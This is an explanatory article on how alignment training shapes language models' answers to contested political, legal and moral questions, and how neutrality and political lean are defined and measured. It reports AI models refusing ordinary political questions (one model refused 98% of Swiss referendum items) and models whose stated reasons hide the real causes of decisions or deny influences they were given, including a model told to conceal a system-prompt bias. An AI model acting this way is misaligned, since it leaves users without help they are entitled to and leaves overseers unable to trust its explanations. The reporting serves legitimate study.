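# How safety and neutrality training affects language models' reasoning about contested political, legal and moral questions

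## Alignment training and the parts of an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them in stages. The early stages teach the model language and a good deal about the world. The later stages, called *alignment training*, shape how the model behaves towards its users. Two kinds of alignment training are relevant to political, legal and moral argument. *Safety training* teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, often by refusing or adding warnings, and *neutrality training* teaches it not to favour a side in political disputes.

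After alignment training, a model may answer "Should voting be compulsory?" quite differently than it did before. The new answer may reach the opposite conclusion, reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or keep the same argument and add a few apologetic sentences around it. Telling these changes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and a way to break an answer into parts.

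### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and yields a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may or may not produce an answer. In an example on a University of New Mexico teaching page, the base and assistant versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, receive the same message from someone who is overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. Only the assistant version has learned that the message is part of a conversation. This makes a base model's "opinion" hard to determine, because if a prompt reads like a campaign leaflet, the model will probably continue the leaflet.

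*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability it gives each answer after its question. This produces an *instruction-tuned model*, which answers as an assistant. Developers can add safety or neutrality at this stage simply by including examples of the behaviour they want, such as a polite refusal to help make a bomb or an answer on abortion that sets out both sides.

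In *preference optimisation* the model learns from comparisons instead. Raters see two answers to one question and pick the better. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those picks. It gives every answer a score *r*, and the fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

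When two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method predates the current assistants, according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), but researchers did not use it to beat plain imitation of example answers until 2022.

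Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model. Its data, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes them, are triples of a question *q*, a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*, and training lowers this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|q)}{\pi_0(y^+|q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|q)}{\pi_0(y^-|q)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the first formula. The constant β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The training should raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

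A developer can add safety or neutrality by telling raters what to prefer. But two answers usually differ in several ways, and a rater's choice does not record which difference decided it. If raters like a gentle tone and gentler answers also tend to reach milder conclusions, the model may learn the tone, the conclusions or both. It also matters who the raters are. In the best-known early work, by Ouyang and colleagues, the raters were not a representative group and the data were almost all in English (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

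Olmo 3 is an open model with a published training recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the stages in order: pretraining, a second round on selected text, an extension to long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the fine-tuning and preference stages, which contained 2.1 million example answers and about 150,000 preference pairs respectively. One safety collection, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or roughly 0.5% and 1.5%. The rest includes ordinary chat, mathematics and logic puzzles. Comparing a base model with its finished version therefore measures the combined effect of all this material, and isolating the effect of the safety data or of one stage requires a narrower experiment.

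### Written principles and the system prompt

Human raters are expensive, and their preferences are hard to inspect, so some developers write down the behaviour they want and have a model apply the text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version Constitutional AI. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against the written principles and revises it, and the revisions become examples for fine-tuning. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, another model picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better, and the picks are used to train a reward model. The training methods are the ones already described, but the examples and picks now come from models applying the principles, so one sentence about political topics in those principles can affect a great many comparisons.

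*Claude's new constitution* reports that Anthropic now uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude generates example conversations, answers and rankings from it. In a separate post, Anthropic describes training Claude on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, both written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The resulting improvement in behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar objects that the constitution explains little about how it is used in training. Outsiders can see little of this process, which is one reason open models such as Olmo are so useful for research.

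In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude by default to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, but they also list needless warnings and caveats among its possible faults. OpenAI also objects to needless caveats. In one example from its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and an answer that opens with ethical questions counts as a violation.

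A developer's last chance to intervene, after training, is the *system prompt*, a text that the developer or a business building on the model places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It leaves the model unchanged, but one line can ask for political balance or the opposite. Askell and Carlsmith let businesses alter Claude's default even-handedness within limits. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and pledges never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

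A system prompt can bias a model's decisions and keep that bias out of its written reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) wrote biases into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for decisions about applicants. In half the cases, they also told the model to keep the bias out of its written reasoning. Their statistical test still detected the bias in 85% of the cases where the model was told to hide it. Anyone who tests a model through a company's app may therefore be testing the system prompt as well.

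### What makes a question contested

A question is *contested* when informed and sincere people still disagree after looking up all the relevant facts. Whether Australia fines citizens who fail to vote is not contested, because anyone can look up the answer. Niskanen Center's *The Why and How of Reasonable Disagreement* gives a similar definition of reasonable disagreement. The idea owes most to the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* sets out the view that such disagreement comes from human reason working normally and does not require anyone to be prejudiced or irrational.

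People can disagree on a contested question because they weigh values differently, read a text differently, or dispute the facts. Disagreement about compulsory voting involves both values and facts. One person may care most that rich and poor have an equal say, while another cares most that the state not make people vote. Both may also doubt whether higher turnout changes what governments do.

For a legal example, suppose a statute forbids "recording" a private conversation without consent, and a phone turns speech into written notes but keeps no sound. Even if two lawyers agree on every fact, one who goes by the ordinary meaning of "recording" may find no offence, while one who goes by the statute's purpose may find exactly what the legislature wanted to stop.

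The moral example comes from an experiment in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). Models had to choose which group of people to save from death, in one case five young people or six old ones. Someone who wants to save the most lives would choose the six, but someone who wants to save the most years of life would probably choose the five.

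### The parts of an answer

Here is an invented answer to the question about voting.

> Voting should probably be compulsory. Where turnout is low, the people who stay at home are often poorer and younger, and governments can afford to ignore them. A small fine would bring most of them to the polls. The law would also make people who object to every candidate turn up, but they can hand in a blank ballot, so they lose little. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the evidence on policy is mixed.

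The *conclusion* is the position the answer supports, here that the state should require voting. Each of the two main *reasons* has a weight. Unequal turnout counts for a lot, while the objectors' freedom counts for little because they can cast a blank ballot.

*Framing* covers order, emphasis, tone, terminology and the number of perspectives. This answer opens with its verdict, puts the case in favour before the case against, and uses the phrase "a small fine" where an opponent might write "punishment for staying at home". The *caveats* are the word "probably" and the last sentence.

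The answer contains no *refusal*, which would be a line such as "I don't take positions on political questions", either alone or before a summary of both sides. A summary that follows a refusal may still imply a conclusion, for example by giving four strong reasons in favour and one weak reason against.

Now take out the caveats and leave everything else alone.

> Voting should be compulsory. Where turnout is low, the people who stay at home are often poorer and younger, and governments can safely ignore them. A small fine would bring most of them to the polls. The law would also require people who object to every candidate to turn up, but they could hand in a blank ballot, so they would lose little.

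This answer supports the same position for the same reasons, though it sounds bolder. A second rewrite restores the caveats and changes how much weight each reason gets.

> Voting should probably not be compulsory. Where turnout is low, the people who stay at home are often poorer and younger, and governments can afford to ignore them. A small fine would bring most of them to the polls. But the law would also require people who object to every candidate to turn up, and a blank ballot does not give them back the choice to stay away. That loss matters more than an even turnout. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the evidence on policy is mixed.

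The second rewrite reverses the conclusion but keeps the caveats word for word. Measuring only hedging would show a large difference between the original and the first rewrite, and almost none between the original and the second. Hedging measures are useful as long as the verdict is measured separately. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the moral verdict alongside the number of confident expressions minus uncertain ones per 100 words of explanation.

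Training could therefore change an answer's conclusion, the reasons given and their weights, or only the presentation, meaning the framing and caveats. It could also change more than one of these, and a refusal may hide any of the changes. A change in the reasons is easy to miss when the conclusion stays the same, but it can still matter. For example, a reader persuaded by the equality argument may go on to support holding elections on a public holiday, while a reader who hears only about civic duty may not.

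### Written reasons and actual causes

The reasons a model gives for a conclusion need not be what produced it. The same is true of the *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before they answer.

The clearest recent evidence comes from the main experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, who had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers, and changed one detail of an application at a time. A detail counted as a hidden influence if it pushed decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model didn't cite religion in either explanation. In one, it treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable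 problem, and in the other it found that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

The model weighted a reason differently to fit a decision that something else had changed. The effect was small, 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, and a yes-or-no loan decision is quite different from an essay on voting. But the result shows that a sensible-looking weighing of reasons can leave out a cause of the decision.

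Asking the model afterwards is not much more reliable. Blandfort and colleagues added short nudges to prompts that gave models life-and-death choices, such as a user's stated preference for one group. They then asked whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the choice and whether it had. In 78% of the cases where a nudge backfired, shifting choices the opposite way, the model identified the nudge but reported that it had made no difference. This varied by model, and DeepSeek's model reported the effect in 92% of its few backfires on the life-and-death task.

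*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studied five small open models acting as judges and found that their explanations changed substantially between conditions even where the decision stayed the same.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as with a long calculation. A model can give a verdict on compulsory voting in a single word, without any written reasoning, so there is less reason to trust its stated grounds on contested questions than in arithmetic. To find out what influenced a conclusion, researchers have to change the wording of the question or the training and see whether the conclusion changes.

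## What political neutrality means and whether a model can have it

A developer who wants raters to reward neutral answers first has to tell them what counts as neutral. People use "neutral" in at least five senses, and an answer can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another.

### Five senses of neutrality

*Taking no position* means giving no verdict, either openly or by presenting the reasons so that they favor one side. A model can still discuss the subject at length. *Presenting all main positions* means describing every view that has serious support, in terms its holders would accept. *Treating both sides alike*, or even-handedness, means responding in the same way to matching requests from opposite sides. For example, someone who asks for an essay against abortion rights should get as much help as someone who asks for one defending them. Anthropic tests its models with pairs of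 this kind. *Stating only what the evidence supports* allows a model to draw a conclusion when the evidence is strong enough. *Declining the subject* means refusing to discuss it, perhaps while suggesting that the user look elsewhere.

Political questions differ in how much they depend on values and on facts. Whether abortion should be legal is mainly a dispute about values, such as the moral status of a fetus and a woman's control over her body. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends on values and also on how many jobs would be lost, which economists have studied for decades without full agreement. It is settled that humans are warming the climate, although in some countries people's answers to that question track how they vote.

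| What the model does | Abortion | Minimum wage | Human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no position | Explains the dispute without a verdict | Describes the research without recommending a rise | Withholds a known answer |
| Presents all main positions | Sets out the case for each side | Sets out competing views on jobs, pay and poverty | Gives doubters a share of the space, if "main" means popular |
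| Treats both sides alike | Writes equally good essays for each side | Writes equally good essays for each side | Writes an equally good essay for denial, or holds both claims to one standard of evidence |
| States only what the evidence supports | Supplies medical and legal facts but reaches no verdict | Reports likely effects and how uncertain they are | Says that humans are the cause |
| Declines the subject | Offers no help with the arguments | Keeps useful research from the user | Keeps a fact from the user |

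In a single answer about abortion, a model can decline to take a side, describe both sides fairly and offer each the same help. Evidence alone can't settle the question, because no fact about fetal development determines how much that development should count morally.

The minimum wage is a less clear case. A model that avoids every disputed claim would have to leave out research that both sides ought to know. A model that follows the evidence can report what studies have found about modest rises and add that less is known about large ones. It should not go on to judge whether higher pay for many workers justifies some lost jobs, because that is a question of value. It could also overstate the evidence by presenting one group of studies as the settled view.

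The senses of neutrality conflict on global warming. An answer that gives scientists and doubters a paragraph each presents both positions and takes neither, but it misleads the reader about the evidence. This is *false balance*, which gives a claim more standing than its evidence warrants. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls it "both-sidesism" and adds that the quality of information may differ between political camps, in which case equal treatment can require a model to include worse information.

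When only one side of a dispute has evidence, even-handedness can mean two different things. It can mean equal help, in which case the model should write an equally persuasive essay for each side, which a student preparing for a debate may well want. It can also mean equal standards, in which case the model should require evidence for both positions.

Separating the facts in a question from the policy dispute often helps a model stay neutral. "Should the state tax carbon to slow warming?" combines the fact that carbon emissions cause warming with a dispute about policy, so a model can state the fact and balance the arguments about the tax. Someone still has to decide where the facts stop, and the two sides of the minimum wage debate disagree about that.

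### OpenAI's definition and test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines several of these senses. It names five axes of bias. A model can dismiss the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts (*user invalidation*), or take up the user's stance and amplify it (*user escalation*). It can present a political opinion as its own (*personal political expression*). It can stress one view and omit others when the user did not ask for one side (*asymmetric coverage*), or decline to answer a political question without a valid reason (*political refusal*).

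A model that meets this definition presents the main positions without taking one, but it must not refuse to discuss the subject. This matches OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among its rules objectivity by default, a willingness to present any point on the spectrum of opinion, and the principle that no topic is off limits. Coverage counts as asymmetric only where several *legitimate* viewpoints exist, so someone has to decide, for example, which doubts about climate change are legitimate before a grader can tell fairness from false balance.

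OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions to test its models, five on each of 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. OpenAI allows a model to match the user's tone, but the reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral whatever the slant of the question.

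Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity and used them to check the grader.

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare.

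GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as those of older models, which is a reason for some caution. Even the reference answers score above zero, so a score is more useful for comparing models than on its own. None of the five axes measures whether an answer is correct.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses about non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate. The main test leaves out answers that draw on web search and covers US English, though OpenAI reports early signs that the same axes apply in other regions. OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised test since.

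### What the US government requires

Since July 2025, the US government has defined neutrality for the language models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only models developed under two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

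Truth-seeking is close to stating only what the evidence supports, and ideological neutrality is close to taking no position. But vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model with a declared slant seems more likely to comply than one with a hidden slant.

The order itself takes a side on a contested question. Its definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it calls these dogma, although people disagree about how far they describe reality. Another of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which anyone would call an error. The order applies only to government purchases and says that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy.

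In October 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), it was still unclear how a company could comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued instructions that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the two principles without mentioning DEI and turns them largely into paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

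- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

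Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own products and receive the complaints about them. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most large developers already had contracts. She points out that agencies kept using Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, after civil society groups sent OMB examples of its conspiratorial answers. The guidance does direct agencies to amend a contract before extending it, so the number of unamended contracts should fall as they come up for renewal.

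The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, has moved away from the order's wording. In its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA repeated both principles and asked contractors for "commercial efforts" to meet them. The draft also barred models from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies, which would have stopped vendors from choosing to decline political subjects.

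According to the law firm Venable (2026), a June draft removed the reference to DEI but forbade contractors to embed partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Another firm, Jenner & Block, noted that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, so trying to comply was not enough. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large technology companies had complained about the principles, among other things. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC called the principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

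The final clause mostly drops both the principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a *class deviation*, a change to purchasing rules that an agency can use at once. The law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

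The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language for both principles. So the order and OMB's guidance remain in effect, but the standard GSA clause now mainly requires factual accuracy.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

EPIC's coalition doubted that anyone could carry out the neutrality requirement, and Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible even in theory. By neutrality they mean impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument has six premises:

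1. Neutrality rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who adopts it already favours some views.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views in the middle are political positions too.
3. Doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger, so silence is not neutral either.
4. Nobody can confirm that an act was neutral. Its consequences are uncertain, and nobody can fully know another person's intentions.
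5. Training data and human raters carry biases into a model, sometimes because a developer wants them to.
6. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

The first four premises concern neutrality anywhere, and the last two concern language models as developers now build them.

These premises support different conclusions. Because neutrality is hard to confirm, people might not recognise a neutral model, but this does not show that none could exist. Biased data and chance make perfect neutrality unlikely, but they do not establish how far a model falls short. The point about moderates is an objection to a model that always recommends a compromise, but not to one that explains several positions and recommends none. Silence sometimes favours the stronger side, though a user who gets no answer about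 abortion from one model can ask elsewhere.

The premise about values is harder to answer, because a model that describes every view respectfully sides with people who think opposing views deserve respect. But Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values like tolerance. Their argument therefore rules out neutrality towards everybody, including those who reject tolerance, but not neutrality between, for example, supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage.

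### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations in place of full neutrality. Some apply to a single output, others to a whole system or to all the models in use.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | A main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives a related fact and no direct answer | The fact may confuse the user or seem to endorse something |
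| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and false balance is a danger |
| Output | Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently, whoever asks | Answers do not fit personal needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model reflects the user's own bias | Users hear their own views back |
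| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | Informed users may still be swayed |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and fails only on control. They write it as

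$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

where *M* gives the system's answers to a question *x*, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background information, such as a user in a liberal state and a user in a conservative one. Reflective neutrality is mirroring under a kinder name, and it directly contradicts uniform neutrality. A developer cannot move towards both at once.

They also checked which output-level approximations of neutrality four models from 2024 and early 2025 were using. For political opinions, they put each of 150 questions into 20 formats, for a total of 3,000 prompts. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%.

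Questions about universal human rights produced the opposite fault, too much balance, if one accepts the researchers' judgement that these rights need no balancing. The researchers wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and two people checked a small sample and found 75% agreement, so small differences between the models mean little.

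One objection to the claim that neutrality is impossible is that people can approach an ideal, and measure how close they are, without ever reaching it, as physicists do when they cool things towards absolute zero. Fisher and colleagues agree, and they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

Neutrality has several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose one model scores 0.02 for refusals and 0.10 for personal opinions, while another scores 0.10 and 0.02, where lower is better. They tie if both faults count equally. If refusals count double, the first model does better, with a total of 0.14 against 0.22. If opinions count double, the second does better by the same margin. The ranking depends on which fault the developer considers worse, which is a judgement about what neutrality means.

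OpenAI reports that both GPT-5 models scored better than GPT-4o and o3 on all five of its axes, so they would score better overall however the axes are weighted. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's definitions and its grader can reasonably call the newer models less biased.

The comparison fails when a change makes an answer more neutral in one sense but less neutral in another. For example, adding a paragraph of doubt to an answer about human-caused warming brings it closer to presenting every popular position but moves it away from what the evidence supports. The objection therefore succeeds only after a developer has said which sense of neutrality is the goal, because "more neutral" otherwise has no definite meaning to measure.

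### Whether the same methods serve censors

Measuring neutrality also doesn't settle who chooses the goal. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods can serve any purpose because they make a model follow whatever values its trainers specify. A government or company can use them to make a model suppress facts or promote its own views, and every improvement in the methods makes that kind of control more effective. Ball and Hackemann count this as misuse if it violates human rights such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

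Developers can control a model's political answers at three stages. Filtering the pretraining text is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot report an event missing from that text unless someone supplies the information later. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation cost less and have lasting effects, although users can sometimes get around them. System prompts and output filters are cheap and quick to change, and they leave the model's knowledge intact.

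Ball and Hackemann give examples from each stage. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship has shaped the available Chinese text. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Changes to Grok's system prompt moved its answers towards Musk's views.

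Censors have other means, and China already keeps Western models out. But a ban is visible to the people it affects, while a user of a quietly filtered model may never learn that anything is missing. Courts in democracies restrain governments, but constitutional protection has gaps. Ball and Hackemann note that in the United States, the First Amendment may to some extent protect a company that slants its own model.

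A better reply is that the tools are indeed the same, but the danger comes from secret, concentrated control over them. The same training methods can make a model hide a massacre or refuse to help someone build a bomb, so abandoning them would remove protection along with the risk. Disclosure, independent testing and competition between models address the control directly. Ball and Hackemann themselves recommend all three and oppose a halt to alignment research. The reply is convincing where auditors can work and users can switch models. It is much weaker under a government that forbids both, where the best hope may be tests that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation.

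Such tests would need to detect withheld facts as well as favouritism. Ball and Hackemann report that DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A chatbot that refused to discuss it with either the government's critics or its defenders would take no position and treat both sides alike, but it would still be hiding a historical fact.

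## Political lean and how the test affects it

Most tests for favouritism measure a *political lean*, a consistent tendency to favour one side of politics in a model's answers. The result depends on the test as well as the model, because whoever designs the test chooses the questions, the answer format and the point that counts as the middle.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, define the lean precisely enough to calculate. They take a set of left-wing statements and a set of right-wing ones. For each set, they subtract the share of statements the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with, which gives *B*<sub>L</sub> for the left and *B*<sub>R</sub> for the right. Then

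$$\text{lean} = \frac{B_R - B_L}{2}$$

which runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, so that *B*<sub>L</sub> is 0.6. If it agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, *B*<sub>R</sub> is −0.4 and the lean is −0.5. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, because it prefers neither side.

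### The main kinds of test

In a *forced-choice test*, the model must pick one of the given options. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

The site doesn't publish its scoring formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one towards neither. A model that ignored the statements and always picked the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, while one that answered at random would average zero, the exact centre. A score near zero can therefore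 come from a moderate model or from one that isn't following the questions.

Questionnaires like this produced the well-known finding of 2023 and 2024 that chatbots lean left and libertarian. David Rozado's studies alone covered 15 political tests and 24 models. Developers have since replaced nearly all of those models, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

*Voting-advice questionnaires* help voters find a party or candidate who agrees with them. The statements are about actual policies, and researchers can compare a model with real politicians instead of an abstract centre. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several models a candidate test from the 2022 general election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models' answers were centrist or left of centre.

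With *open questions*, the model answers in its own words, and a person or another model judges which position the answer supports. *Writing tasks* are similar, but the model writes an essay, blog post or poem without being asked for its view. The largest collection, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), combines 3,916 requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings, giving about 2.5 million prompts.

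Finally, researchers can show members of the public a model's answers and ask which way the answers slant. These *user ratings* measure the slant people notice, which may differ from what an expert would find.

### What a forced choice removes

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gives the example "The government should regulate corporations more." In conversation, a model could respond with a paragraph on consumer protection and another on the cost to business, without taking a side. On a forced-choice test, it has to agree or disagree, and either answer counts as a political position. If neutrality training has taught the model to present both sides, it can't do that on the test.

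Removing the neutral answer can make a small lean look large. Suppose a model that may write freely gives neutral answers to 80 out of 100 left-wing statements, agrees with 15 and disagrees with 5. Its *B*<sub>L</sub> is 0.10. If it can't answer neutrally and the 80 statements split three to one, as the other 20 did, it agrees with 75 statements and disagrees with 25. Its *B*<sub>L</sub> is then 0.50, which is five times as large but in the same direction.

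Real models may not show such a clear split. Faulborn and colleagues found that asking models for a number from 1 to 5, instead of a written answer, shifted their scores much more than other changes to the instructions did, and in no consistent direction.

### Whether questionnaire scores track politics

Scores on a valid test of political lean should depend on politics and little else. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, using four small open models that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarising. They then collected 2,693 sets of Political Compass scores, using ten prompts and several text-generation settings.

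The prompts and fine-tuning affected the scores a lot, but the generation settings had little effect. The content of the fine-tuning data hardly seemed to matter. Counting each combination of model and task as one case, fine-tuning on neutral text significantly shifted the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and fine-tuning on political text did so in 13. Each kind of text significantly shifted the economic score in 11 cases. Results were similar on 8 Values, another popular questionnaire.

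Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. The comparison is a bit loose, because fine-tuning on neutral text alters the model and could weaken some of its earlier alignment training, which might actually change its politics. The counts also ignore the size of each shift. In the classification task, for example, political text shifted Gemma's social score decisively, while neutral text shifted it only marginally.

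Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses the Political Compass to compare a model before and after training. A shift in the score after safety training could come from the safety examples or from further training of any kind. To tell these apart, researchers need a control model given the same amount of training on neutral text. Without one, the shift is weak evidence that the content of the training changed the model's politics.

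### Principles and actual ballots

A model's questionnaire answers may also poorly predict its choice on a specific law. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year.

The first test was Smartvote, a voting-advice questionnaire with 75 questions, 67 of which suited the analysis. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The second test used 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models read government texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail, and voted yes or no. The main comparison used the short German summaries and excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98% of those questions.

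On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and less with each party further to the right. The average correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it was −0.77. On the referendums it was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist and centre-right parties. The correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight models, and a shift in the same direction for all eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

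Agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats but by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. The exact sizes of these drops partly reflect the change from four possible answers to two. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its votes would be closer to the left or the right, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

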